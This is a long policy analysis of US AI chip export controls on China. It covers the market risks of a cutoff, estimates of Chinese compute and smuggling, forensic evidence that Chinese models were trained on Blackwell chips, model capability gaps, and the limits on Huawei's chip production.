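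Phasing in a restriction would also give Chinese companies such as Alibaba time to prepare. BIS rejected a longer notice period in 2023 because it feared stockpiling. Chinese companies that rent chips could use the time to finish training models and copy them to China. A phased restriction on rentals is still probably easier to defend than one on shipments, since rented chips stay abroad when the contract ends. But hawks who think the next two years will decide the AI race have good reason to reject both kinds of phased restriction.

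Phasing in the cutoff would do less for share prices. Investors don't wait for lost sales to appear in the accounts, so most of the fall would come when Washington announced the plan. If investors pay 25 times a year's earnings for a share, delaying a permanent loss of earnings by one year reduces the fall in the share's value by only about a twenty-fifth. The main benefit of a gradual cutoff would be fewer bankruptcies among operators and fewer bad loans. Share prices would partly recover if investors had feared those bankruptcies.

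A gradual plan would also have to be believable. On ChinaTalk's *Jensen Returns*, Jordan Schneider compared the pressure to bring back Huang with fights over the US debt ceiling, where Congress comes close to default until markets panic, then gives in. In *Geopolitics Takes Huang Down, Economics Brings Him Back* (2026), the political scientist John Mearsheimer similarly argued that Trump pressed for Huang's return because Nvidia is too important to the American economy to fail.

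If politicians retreat whenever chip shares fall, a cutoff may not last long enough to cause a recession. But McGuire expected Huang's return to add to the volatility, because it left the investigations into Nvidia unresolved. Investors could plan around a timetable set in law, because it would be harder to reverse than a BIS rule. But it would also be harder to suspend if the shock were worse than Congress expected.

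### If China is so small, why the alarm?

The Breitbart Business Digest of 17 November challenged this argument by asking why a cutoff would cause alarm if China is a small part of chipmakers' sales. Chipmakers can't easily reply that China's true share is large but hidden, because that would mean the hawks were right about smuggling and rentals, and it would raise questions about what the companies had told investors. Calacanis and Palihapitiya can give that reply, but it makes the sales they want to protect look worse.

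A better reply is that losing even a small customer can matter a lot to a company whose share price depends on growth. Mint reports that analysts expect Nvidia's revenue to grow 73% over the next financial year. Suppose it takes in $100 this year and investors expect $173 next year, of which $15 depends on China. Without China, revenue would be $158, only 9% less than expected, but growth would drop by about a fifth, from 73% to 58%. Slower growth can lower both the earnings forecast and the multiple of earnings that investors will pay for the shares.

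Neoclouds' debt leaves them little room for error, so losing 10% of their tenants could bankrupt some of them even if it barely affected Nvidia's financial results. A ban might also lead investors to expect tougher AI regulation in general, which would affect even companies that sell nothing to China.

These answers explain why a small loss could do a lot of damage, but they also imply that losing sales to China is only one possible trigger. If AI shares are so fragile, a disappointing quarter at OpenAI or a rise in interest rates could have the same effect. In an interview covered by Freedom Bunker's *Gensler Warns AI Bubble Will Burst Before 2028* (2026), Gary Gensler, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission under Biden, said he expects neocloud bankruptcies and a weaker economy before November 2028 because companies have invested too much and lenders have lent too freely. If he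 is right, continued sales to China might at best delay the crash. A cutoff could still bring it forward, or make it worse by removing buyers when chipmakers need them most.

According to 24/7 Wall St., the analyst Dan Ives told CNBC that Nvidia's stock would still be cheap if the company lost 15 to 20% of its revenue, and he kept recommending it. That contradicts the fourth step, since a cheap stock has less of a growth premium to lose.

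The second step also conflicts with the hawks' point that AI chips are scarce, so other buyers should take most of the chips China would have bought. If they wouldn't, demand is already weakening and the boom is in trouble with or without China. *Thinking the Thinkable on an AI Market Correction* (War on the Rocks, 2025) predicted that a crash would create a glut of chips and that companies would then press Washington to loosen export controls. So if chipmakers lobby to sell to China after their shares fall, that won't prove that losing Chinese customers caused the fall.

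Several of the argument's premises can be checked. Company filings and customs data can narrow estimates of chipmakers' revenue from China, including sales through Malaysia and Singapore. If other buyers can't absorb the chips, rents for H100s should fall and Nvidia's delivery times should shorten in the months after November 2026. Washington also tightened the controls in 2022, 2023 and 2025, and share prices from those periods can show whether chipmakers' market value fell by more than the value of the lost sales. Those periods are less useful for testing the later steps, from chip shares to lenders and households, because AI companies had borrowed much less at the time.

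## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

A cutoff might be worth some damage to chipmakers if it held back Chinese AI. Four years of controls have almost certainly left Chinese developers with less compute than they would otherwise have bought, but how much this has slowed their models is harder to tell. In early December 2026, the best Chinese model that anyone could download was about three months behind the best American model on sale. But its developer appears to have used Blackwell chips, which the US government is not known to have licensed for China, so leaks in the controls may partly explain the short gap.

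### How much compute China has

Researchers usually count compute in "H100-equivalents", found by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as one because it does arithmetic at the same speed, and a Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.3. Like TPP, the unit doesn't measure memory or the links between chips, so it understates the usefulness of the H20, which counts as only 0.15 but has fast memory that suits it to running models.

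In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), Aqib Zakaria added up licensed sales, diverted chips, Chinese-made chips and rented foreign capacity and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A companion article by a colleague who hadn't seen his number started from demand instead. It estimates that China's chatbots, video generators, surveillance systems and other uses keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Allowing for idle time and adding chips for training brings that to 558,000. The article then assumes that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million. Its plausible range for that share is 10 to 30%, which would put the total anywhere from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. Both estimates could therefore be far off, even though they agree closely.

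China can't use all the chips it has bought under license because of Beijing's import block, which complicates what should be the easiest part of the count. The roughly 600,000 H200s reported to be in Hong Kong would add more than a fifth to Zakaria's total if regulators let them into the mainland.

David Feith told the Senate that an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted by the end of 2025, which matches an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch is almost certain that the true figure is above 300,000. Its middle estimate is somewhat higher than those of ChinaTalk and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, but within their margins of error.

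Dylan Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, published a figure in November that could be much larger. The firm says more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has ended up in China, not counting chips such as the H20 that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* calculates that this is enough power for 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s. That calculation uses only the chip's power rating, and SemiAnalysis hasn't explained its own conversion. An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole servers, it corresponds to about 1.2 million H200s, which is within Epoch's range.

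The known cases make up only a small part of these totals. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other men over the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth went on to China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company that officials say never had the data-centre space for so many servers. The accused allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels from genuine servers, then stuck the labels on dummy servers for inspectors to find.

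Loan documents show that a Shanghai company pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as collateral to a local bank, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Jensen Huang once said such racks, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle.

Rented capacity may be about as large as diverted capacity. Chris Miller cites an estimate that Chinese technology companies rent a fifth of their compute, which would be about 540,000 H100-equivalents if applied to Zakaria's total. UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models* cites an Epoch estimate that Malaysia imported about 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025, though not all of them serve Chinese customers. One Malaysian project involves about 36,000 Blackwells for ByteDance, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese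 Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Those chips would be equivalent to more than 80,000 H100s.

That is about as much compute as Huawei has at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) put the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents on 6 November. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, inferred how much power the site could use, and used Huawei's sales to estimate that it held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

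The world's largest AI data centre had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the record has doubled every seven months since. By that measure, Huawei's site is 27 months behind. Chinese models are only a few months behind, so either their developers can manage without such large sites or they are getting compute from somewhere other than Huawei.

### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

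There is now technical evidence that some of them are getting it from Nvidia. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published the Unemployment Labs report on 12 November 2026. He examined open-weight models, which anyone can download, for traces of the chips developers used to create them.

Before training begins, software fills a model with random-looking numbers generated from a single number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence, but the software splits the job among the chip's processing units, so the number of units determines where each value lands. In DePue's simplified example, which Kasanmascheff repeats in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, if 48 workers share the job, one of them fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but if 40 share it, that worker fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Hopper chips have 132 units, the Blackwell B200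 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

Training changes most of the starting numbers but can leave some alone, such as those reserved for symbols that never appear in the training text. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for any that reproduced these leftovers. Six models released since April 2026 matched Blackwell chips:

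- DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro
- Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro
- MiniMax-M3
- Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash

Earlier models from the same four companies matched Hopper. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with further training, so there may be only five separate cases.

With six trillion attempts, some combinations will match by luck. DePue calculates that the best lucky match should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation, while the strongest matches for the six models were between 49 and 1,385. He also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. That test can't rule out occasional mistakes, since a method with a 12% error rate would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 24 right.

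DePue's tests on real chips are more convincing. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of numbers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and an H100 reproduced none. An AMD chip with half its units switched off could produce the same layouts, but DePue ruled out that explanation for V4-Flash and thinks it very unlikely for the others. The AMD chip would also need a US licence.

Outsiders have checked only part of DePue's work. He says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed his results, but he doesn't name them, and both companies compete with the Chinese developers. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, DePue's public code didn't yet include the data for V4-Pro and K3.1 Pro in mid-November, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

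The traces show which chip generated the starting numbers. A developer could in theory generate them on a Blackwell and train the model on something else, although that would be odd. The traces also can't show where the chip was. Chinese companies could still legally rent Blackwells abroad when DePue published, so a match doesn't prove diversion. The White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios had earlier accused Moonshot of using banned chips, citing American intelligence. China's embassy called accusations that Moonshot had trained on restricted chips in third countries "entirely unfounded".

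Some Chinese developers seem not to have made the switch. The newest models DePue could test from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun matched Hopper. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips, and DePue found no trace of Nvidia chips in it. He couldn't test models with private weights.

DePue also estimated how many chips each training run needed. He calculated the number of operations with a standard approximation, multiplying six by the number of parameters the model uses at each step and by the number of word fragments in its training text. He then divided by the speed of a Blackwell at 35% of its peak. Over two to three months, MiniMax-M3 would have needed 500 to 600 Blackwells and Kimi K3 2,000 to 3,000. These are his best guesses, and his full range for K3 is 1,000 to 8,000. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for the older DeepSeek-V3, and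 DeepSeek has said it used 2,048.

Three thousand Blackwells equal only about 7,000 H100s, or roughly a quarter of 1% of Zakaria's total. The internet companies that had each received about 10,000 licensed H200s by November could in principle train a model of K3's size on those alone. To prevent a single training run like that, the controls would have to stop almost every chip. They are more likely to limit the experiments that come before it and the number of people who can use the finished model.

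### What a gap in months measures

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out.

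Other tests show longer gaps. In October, Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on the questions in a public test, deliberately or by accident, which may explain some of the difference. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi also thought K3 did better on benchmarks than it would in practice, and guessed it was about six months behind.

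All these figures compare China with the United States. Measuring the effect of the controls would require comparing China's progress with what it would have been without them. Chinese developers might have been level or ahead, or they might have been three months behind anyway, in which case the controls have achieved nothing so far.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a poor test of what China can do under the controls, since it appears to have been developed using chips that the controls should have kept out of the country. If Moonshot rented or smuggled them, its success is evidence that the rules had gaps, not that Chinese developers would do just as well if Washington closed those gaps.

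Distillation from American models also narrows the gap. thezvi considers it clear that Moonshot distilled K3 partly from Claude, though he thinks this explains only some of its performance. A developer that distills from the leader's model gets some of the benefit of the leader's training, so it can stay close behind with much less compute, though it would have more trouble overtaking the leader this way.

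The trend in the gap might be more revealing than its size. If the controls work as their supporters hope, Chinese models should fall further behind as their developers' chips age. There is little sign of that yet. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a September report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, which measured models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Mozilla found that open models were 4.4 months behind but improving faster. Their task length was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and the recent gains coincide with the arrival of Blackwell traces in Chinese ones.

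Benchmark scores also don't depend on how many people a company can serve. Mozilla's setup for running Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses at least 64 AI chips. Moonshot would get the same score with ten such clusters or a thousand, but with a thousand it could serve a hundred times as many customers. Cloud companies outside China can download K3 and run it on their own chips, so a Chinese model can be popular worldwide while its developer is short of compute at home.

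### What Chinese developers say about shortages

Chinese companies have repeatedly called the shortage of AI chips their greatest bottleneck, according to a 2025 report by the Institute for Progress, which supports the controls. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that in January Chinese technology leaders tempered expectations that their country would soon take the lead. Martin Lau gave a similar warning in November about Tencent's next model.

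The clearest account of a delay concerns DeepSeek. SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips had delayed training of DeepSeek's next generation of models, and that the company still ran most of its services on Western hardware. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 but did not release V4 until April 2026, and V4 contains traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If both SemiAnalysis and DePue are right, DeepSeek tried Chinese chips, lost time and returned to Nvidia. The delay would then be a direct result of the controls, or of Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips, which is partly a response to the controls.

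A Huawei executive took the opposite view in 2025, saying Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells the replacements. Nvidia has also cited Huawei's progress, arguing that Chinese buyers have no need to smuggle Nvidia chips. Developers, however, have reasons to exaggerate the shortage, because complaining about it may persuade Beijing to allow more imports and also gives them an excuse for a disappointing model.

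The prices companies pay are better evidence than their statements. The price of H200 servers in mainland China tripled in a year, which wouldn't have happened if Huawei's chips met companies' needs or if smugglers could bring in enough Nvidia chips.

The shortage has probably made Chinese developers more efficient too. SemiAnalysis gives the example of large batches, in which a chip handles many users' requests together so that each slow fetch from memory serves all of them. Such methods offset part of the controls' effect, but American companies can use them on more chips.

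### What China might have built without controls

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) summarises one of the few quantitative estimates, produced by the Institute for Progress. The institute estimates that having 16 times as much training compute as China would give the United States a capability lead of about 13 months, but that distillation cuts this lead roughly in half, to about 6.5 months.

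A factor of 16 is four doublings, so if each doubling represents the same amount of time, it represents about 3.25 months. Combining this figure with a separate Institute for Progress model of compute production in 2026 allows a rough estimate of the controls' effect. With no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the American compute advantage would be 21 to 49 times. With unrestricted H200 sales, it would shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and how developers use the newest chips.

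Going from 6.7 to 21 takes 1.6 doublings, or about five months, and going from 1.2 to 49 takes 5.4 doublings, or about 17 months. If distillation halves these figures, perfectly enforced controls would delay Chinese AI by roughly three to nine months. The calculation is crude because it assumes that developers use all the chips made in a year for training and that each doubling has the same effect. The actual controls leaked, so their effect on the models of 2026 was presumably smaller.

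The effect of the controls also depends on how many chips China would have bought without them. Chris McGuire calculates in a report for the Council on Foreign Relations that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. If each chip cost $30,000, they would cost $90 billion in total. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that China's largest technology companies would spend about $102 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $764 billion for their American counterparts. Unless the Chinese companies had raised their budgets, they could hardly have bought the chips as well as the buildings and power equipment to run them. But their budgets may be low partly because they can't buy the chips they want.

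American companies would therefore probably have had more compute even without the controls. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the American share of the computing performance in its worldwide dataset at about 75% in early 2025 and the Chinese share at 15%. The controls can explain only part of that fivefold lead.

ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* adds that Chinese compute is spread among rival companies, which would have to pool it to match the largest American developers. Selling China more chips would not have removed that disadvantage.

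### What the November rule should change

The licence threshold for rented compute is low enough to affect training runs like those DePue identified. A B200 has a total processing performance of about 36,000, so the limit of 12 million equals about 330 B200s. By DePue's best estimate, even the smallest run on his list needed more than that. If the Bureau of Industry and Security refuses the licences, Chinese developers will find it much harder to train a leading model in Malaysia or Thailand.

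Any slowdown from the rule would probably become visible around the middle of 2027. Existing rentals can continue until 17 February 2027, which leaves time to finish a training run that began in November, and developers then spend time refining and testing a model before they release it. Most Chinese models released before spring 2027 will therefore provide little evidence of the rule's effect. A shortage could affect users sooner, through higher prices, tighter usage limits or product delays.

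A comparison between developers would be more informative than the overall gap. If developers that had been renting compute abroad slow down after February while those with their own chips keep their pace, the rule is the likely cause. If neither group slows down, the renters may have moved to data centres in Virginia, found smuggled chips, or not needed so much compute, or Beijing may have released the H200s from Hong Kong.

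DePue's method could help separate these explanations, since a model started in mid-2027 on newly acquired Blackwells should still carry traces of those chips. But developers now know about the method and can evade it by generating the starting numbers on a different chip, overwriting the leftovers, or keeping their weights private. A lack of Blackwell traces in future models will therefore be weaker evidence than their presence was in November.

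Supporters of the controls would also have to say how much of a slowdown they want. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needed to be, and no one had a clear answer. A three-month delay might be decisive if AI systems are about to take over AI research, but of little use if the important effects arrive over decades.

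Internal records from the Chinese companies would be the best evidence, because they would show which training runs a developer postponed for lack of chips, how much capacity it rented and how many customers it turned away. Some of this may become public soon. In July, Moonshot told investors that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by thezvi. Its prospectus would have to describe the main risks to the business, which surely include access to compute.

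## Can Chinese chips replace American ones?

A lasting cutoff would matter much less if Chinese companies could buy enough good chips at home. As of early December 2026, Huawei's newest chip runs models well enough for DeepSeek to serve customers on it, though it does about a third of the work of an Nvidia Blackwell. Training a leading model on Chinese chips is harder, and few developers claim to have done it. But the main problem is quantity. Epoch AI estimates that the chips produced in 2026 by Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, will provide less than 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's.

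### How the chips compare

The speeds below are in trillions of operations per second, without the sparsity shortcut. Most of Huawei's figures come from *Ascend 910*, a reference page that draws on the company's white paper, and from *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, a Tom's Hardware article on the company's September roadmap. The 910C's speed is the total for a 384-chip system in SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, divided by 384. Alibaba's figures are from Wccftech's *Alibaba Targets NVIDIA Hopper With Zhenwu M890 AI Chip*. The Cambricon figure is the least reliable because it comes from *Intelligence Portal* (2026), an anonymous compilation that rates the Siyuan 590 at 40 to 50% of an H100.

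The table's figures for the H200 and Rubin come from Nvidia. The Blackwell speeds are Nvidia's figures for a rack of 72 chips, converted to per-chip speeds. Blackwell's memory and power figures come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*.

| Chip | Available | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Early 2025 | 780 | – | 128 | 3.2 | – |
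| Huawei Ascend 950PR (Atlas 350 card) | March 2026 | 425 | 804 | 112 | 1.4 | Under 600 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 547 | 1,034 | 144 | 4.0 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 (planned) | – | 2,000 | 288 | 9.6 | – |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | Late 2024 | 400–500 | – | – | – | – |
| Alibaba Zhenwu M890 | 2026 | 600 | – | 144 | – | – |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 990 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 700 |
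| Nvidia Blackwell (GB300) | 2025 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 278 | 8.0 | 1,400 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 288 | 19.2 | About 2,500, including its share of the data centre |

The gap between Chinese and American chips depends on the task. When someone sends a chatbot a question, the chip first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill that takes a lot of arithmetic. The chip then writes the answer one token at a time, reading the model's parameters from memory at every step. This stage, called decoding, depends mostly on memory bandwidth. The 950DT has about half the H200's arithmetic speed but 83% of its bandwidth, so it should come closest to the H200 in decoding.

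Nvidia's Rubin is 17 times as fast as Huawei's 950DT in 8-bit arithmetic and seven times as fast in 16-bit, and it has about five times the memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's headline figure of a 17.5-fold gap by next year is for 4-bit arithmetic, which suits running models better than training them.

Huawei's 2026 chips are slower at 16-bit arithmetic than its 2025 chip, as McGuire noticed in the company's roadmap. They are also less energy-efficient than American chips. The Atlas 350 card performs about 1.3 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each watt, compared with 2.8 trillion for the H200 and 3.6 trillion for Blackwell. Rubin performs about 7 trillion, even counting the power used by the rest of the building. China has plenty of electricity, so this inefficiency is more of an expense than a barrier.

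### What limits production

A factory prints circuits on a silicon wafer with light, cuts the wafer into pieces called dies, and joins the working dies to memory in a package. Huawei and its suppliers have trouble at each step.

The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto chips, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML makes these machines, and it can't sell them to China. Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, uses older machines that use light with a longer wavelength and can't print such fine lines in one pass. SMIC therefore exposes the same layer several times with different patterns, which takes more machine time and creates more chances for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects China to have no EUV machines of its own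 until after 2030.

Defects land on a wafer more or less at random and can stop a die from working, so a bigger die is more likely to fail. In a simple model, the share of working dies, or yield, is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70% yield. That implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect rate, an 800-square-millimetre AI die would have a yield of 12%.

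Manufacturing defects probably explain why Huawei's 950 is slower than its 910C. Each 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. For the 950, which depends more on SMIC, Huawei shrank the dies to about 400 square millimetres. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, the smaller size would raise the yield, or the share of dies that work, from about 18% to 35%. More dies would also fit on each wafer, so each wafer would produce over three times as many working dies. Cambricon's yield on its best chips was just 20%, according to TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production*.

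High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently the tightest limit. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before American controls on HBM took effect around the start of 2025, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. After that, they will depend on smugglers and on Chinese makers, mainly CXMT. CXMT was using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and should reach 30,000 by the end of 2026. Huawei has also found a way to use less HBM. Its 950PR chip appears to use slower, more plentiful memory, which is acceptable for prefill, leaving the scarce HBM for the 950DT.

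Packaging places the dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a base that connects them with thousands of tiny wires. Huawei can't use TSMC's packaging technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*, but Chinese companies have packaged chips for decades and are good at it. Mistakes are still expensive, because a failed package wastes working dies and HBM. Epoch AI assumes that one in five packages fails.

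### How much compute Huawei can produce

Epoch AI's middle estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's estimated 5.9 million chips are worth 23 million. Converting each part of Huawei's total shows how much depends on memory:

- 750,000 950PRs with slower memory: about 380,000 H100-equivalents
- 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM: about 340,000
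- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM: about 120,000
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM: about 40,000

More than 40% of the total therefore depends on foreign memory. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM would give about 120,000, and including the 950PR as well would give about 500,000. The Institute for Progress range that Feith cited is equivalent to roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100s, well below Epoch AI's figure. By both estimates, Huawei's output is at most a few percent of American output.

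Counting chips without adjusting for how powerful they are can make Chinese production look much larger. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026) cites figures from the research firm IDC that put Huawei's shipments at 572,000 in the first half of 2026, not far behind Nvidia's 678,000 in China. It also cites a forecast by TrendForce, another research firm, that shipments of high-end AI chips in China will reach 5 million in 2026.

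Even 1.5 million may be too high. Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Divided among 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 each, half the reported price of an Atlas 350 card. Big discounts for large customers could explain the gap, as could growth in orders since Huawei made the forecast.

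In September, Huawei brought its 960DT chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027. Each 960DT should be about twice as fast as a 950DT, but it also needs twice as much memory. If memory remains the bottleneck, Huawei could make only half as many, and its total compute would hardly change. Producing more high-bandwidth memory would raise that total much more. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of Epoch's middle estimate for Nvidia's output in 2028.

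### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack. Each Huawei chip is about a third as fast as one of Nvidia's, so the whole system has nearly twice the computing speed. According to SemiAnalysis, it also has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth.

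Spreading a model over more chips works well for a "mixture of experts", a type of model that has many specialised parts and uses only a few for each token. With the parts spread out, each chip has less to store and fetch. The messages between chips are frequent but tiny, so slower links do less harm.

The extra chips use a lot of power. Matching one GB300's 8-bit speed takes just over six Atlas 350 cards, which together can draw 3.7 kilowatts, compared with 1.4 for the GB300. They also need much more networking. Nvidia can connect 72 chips with copper cables inside one rack, while Huawei has to run optical links between racks. Huawei calculates that a system of 4,096 chips would need 48,000 ordinary optical modules, or about 12 per chip. For its next system, it plans to replace them with more powerful units, 5,500 in total.

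Beyond a certain size, Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. Its largest design for the 950DT links 8,192 chips in layers, so congestion may delay data travelling between distant chips. Engineers have to place the work so that chips exchanging the most data are close together. Larger systems also have more parts that can fail. The version Huawei showed in July 2026 had only 1,024 chips. The company says it has deployed more than 1,000 linked systems of various kinds, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026).

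Connecting chips doesn't solve the shortage either. A 384-chip system needs memory for all 384 chips, so the more chips Huawei puts in each system, the fewer systems it can sell.

### Running models and training them

The best evidence so far of commercial use came on 1 December 2026, when DeepSeek said that Ascend 950DT chips were handling large-scale live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model and published the software it uses to run the model on them. With prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, the typical user waits 277 milliseconds for the answer to begin. Each chip earns 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*.

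DeepSeek also gave figures for an unnamed rival chip. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* reports that the rival responds in 205 milliseconds and that the Ascend earns only about 37% as much per hour. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* identifies the rival as a Blackwell-class Nvidia chip and puts the Ascend at about 30% of Blackwell's speed in decoding and a third in prefill, which is better than the Ascend's arithmetic speed alone would suggest.

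DeepSeek didn't disclose what it pays for chips or electricity. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for an Nvidia B300. At those prices, the Ascend would earn about a quarter less than the B300 for each dollar spent on chips. But Nvidia chips cost far more in China, where even an older H200 costs over $110,000 at October's server prices. An Ascend may well be the better buy there for a company that only wants to run models.

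Training depends more on arithmetic speed, and the Ascend trails Blackwell by more there than in memory bandwidth. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from engineers sent by Huawei. DeepSeek's later V4 models showed signs that Blackwell chips had been used. A possible counterexample is LongCat-2.0, which Meituan says it trained on specialised AI chips, although those chips weren't necessarily Chinese.

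Huawei says tests of the 950DT for training have gone well, and it expects many Chinese developers to start training on it in 2027. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips as long as they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Developers could still train on Chinese chips at a higher cost. A complete cutoff would therefore probably slow training more than it would disrupt existing chatbots.

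### Do bans speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that Washington has given Huawei and Cambricon a "captive market", which subsidies alone couldn't do. Investment, orders and output did grow after Washington tightened the controls, but they also grew at other times:

- Before October 2022: Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014 and a larger one in 2019. Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019, with TSMC making the dies, but struggled for years to win large orders, according to Mediafax's *marile companii chineze din domeniul tehnologiei se înghesuie să-și asigure cipuri AI*.
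- After the rules of October 2022 and October 2023: Beijing started a third fund in May 2024, with 344 billion yuan, according to *Intelligence Portal*. Huawei also got around the controls. Epoch AI says it bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through another company.
- After the limits on HBM in December 2024 and the H20 in April 2025: Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and earned $7.5 billion from them. Chinese companies together delivered 1.65 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*.
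- After Washington allowed H200 sales in January 2026: Huawei forecast 60% more revenue, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Cambricon expected its revenue to at least double. Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44% in the first half of the year.

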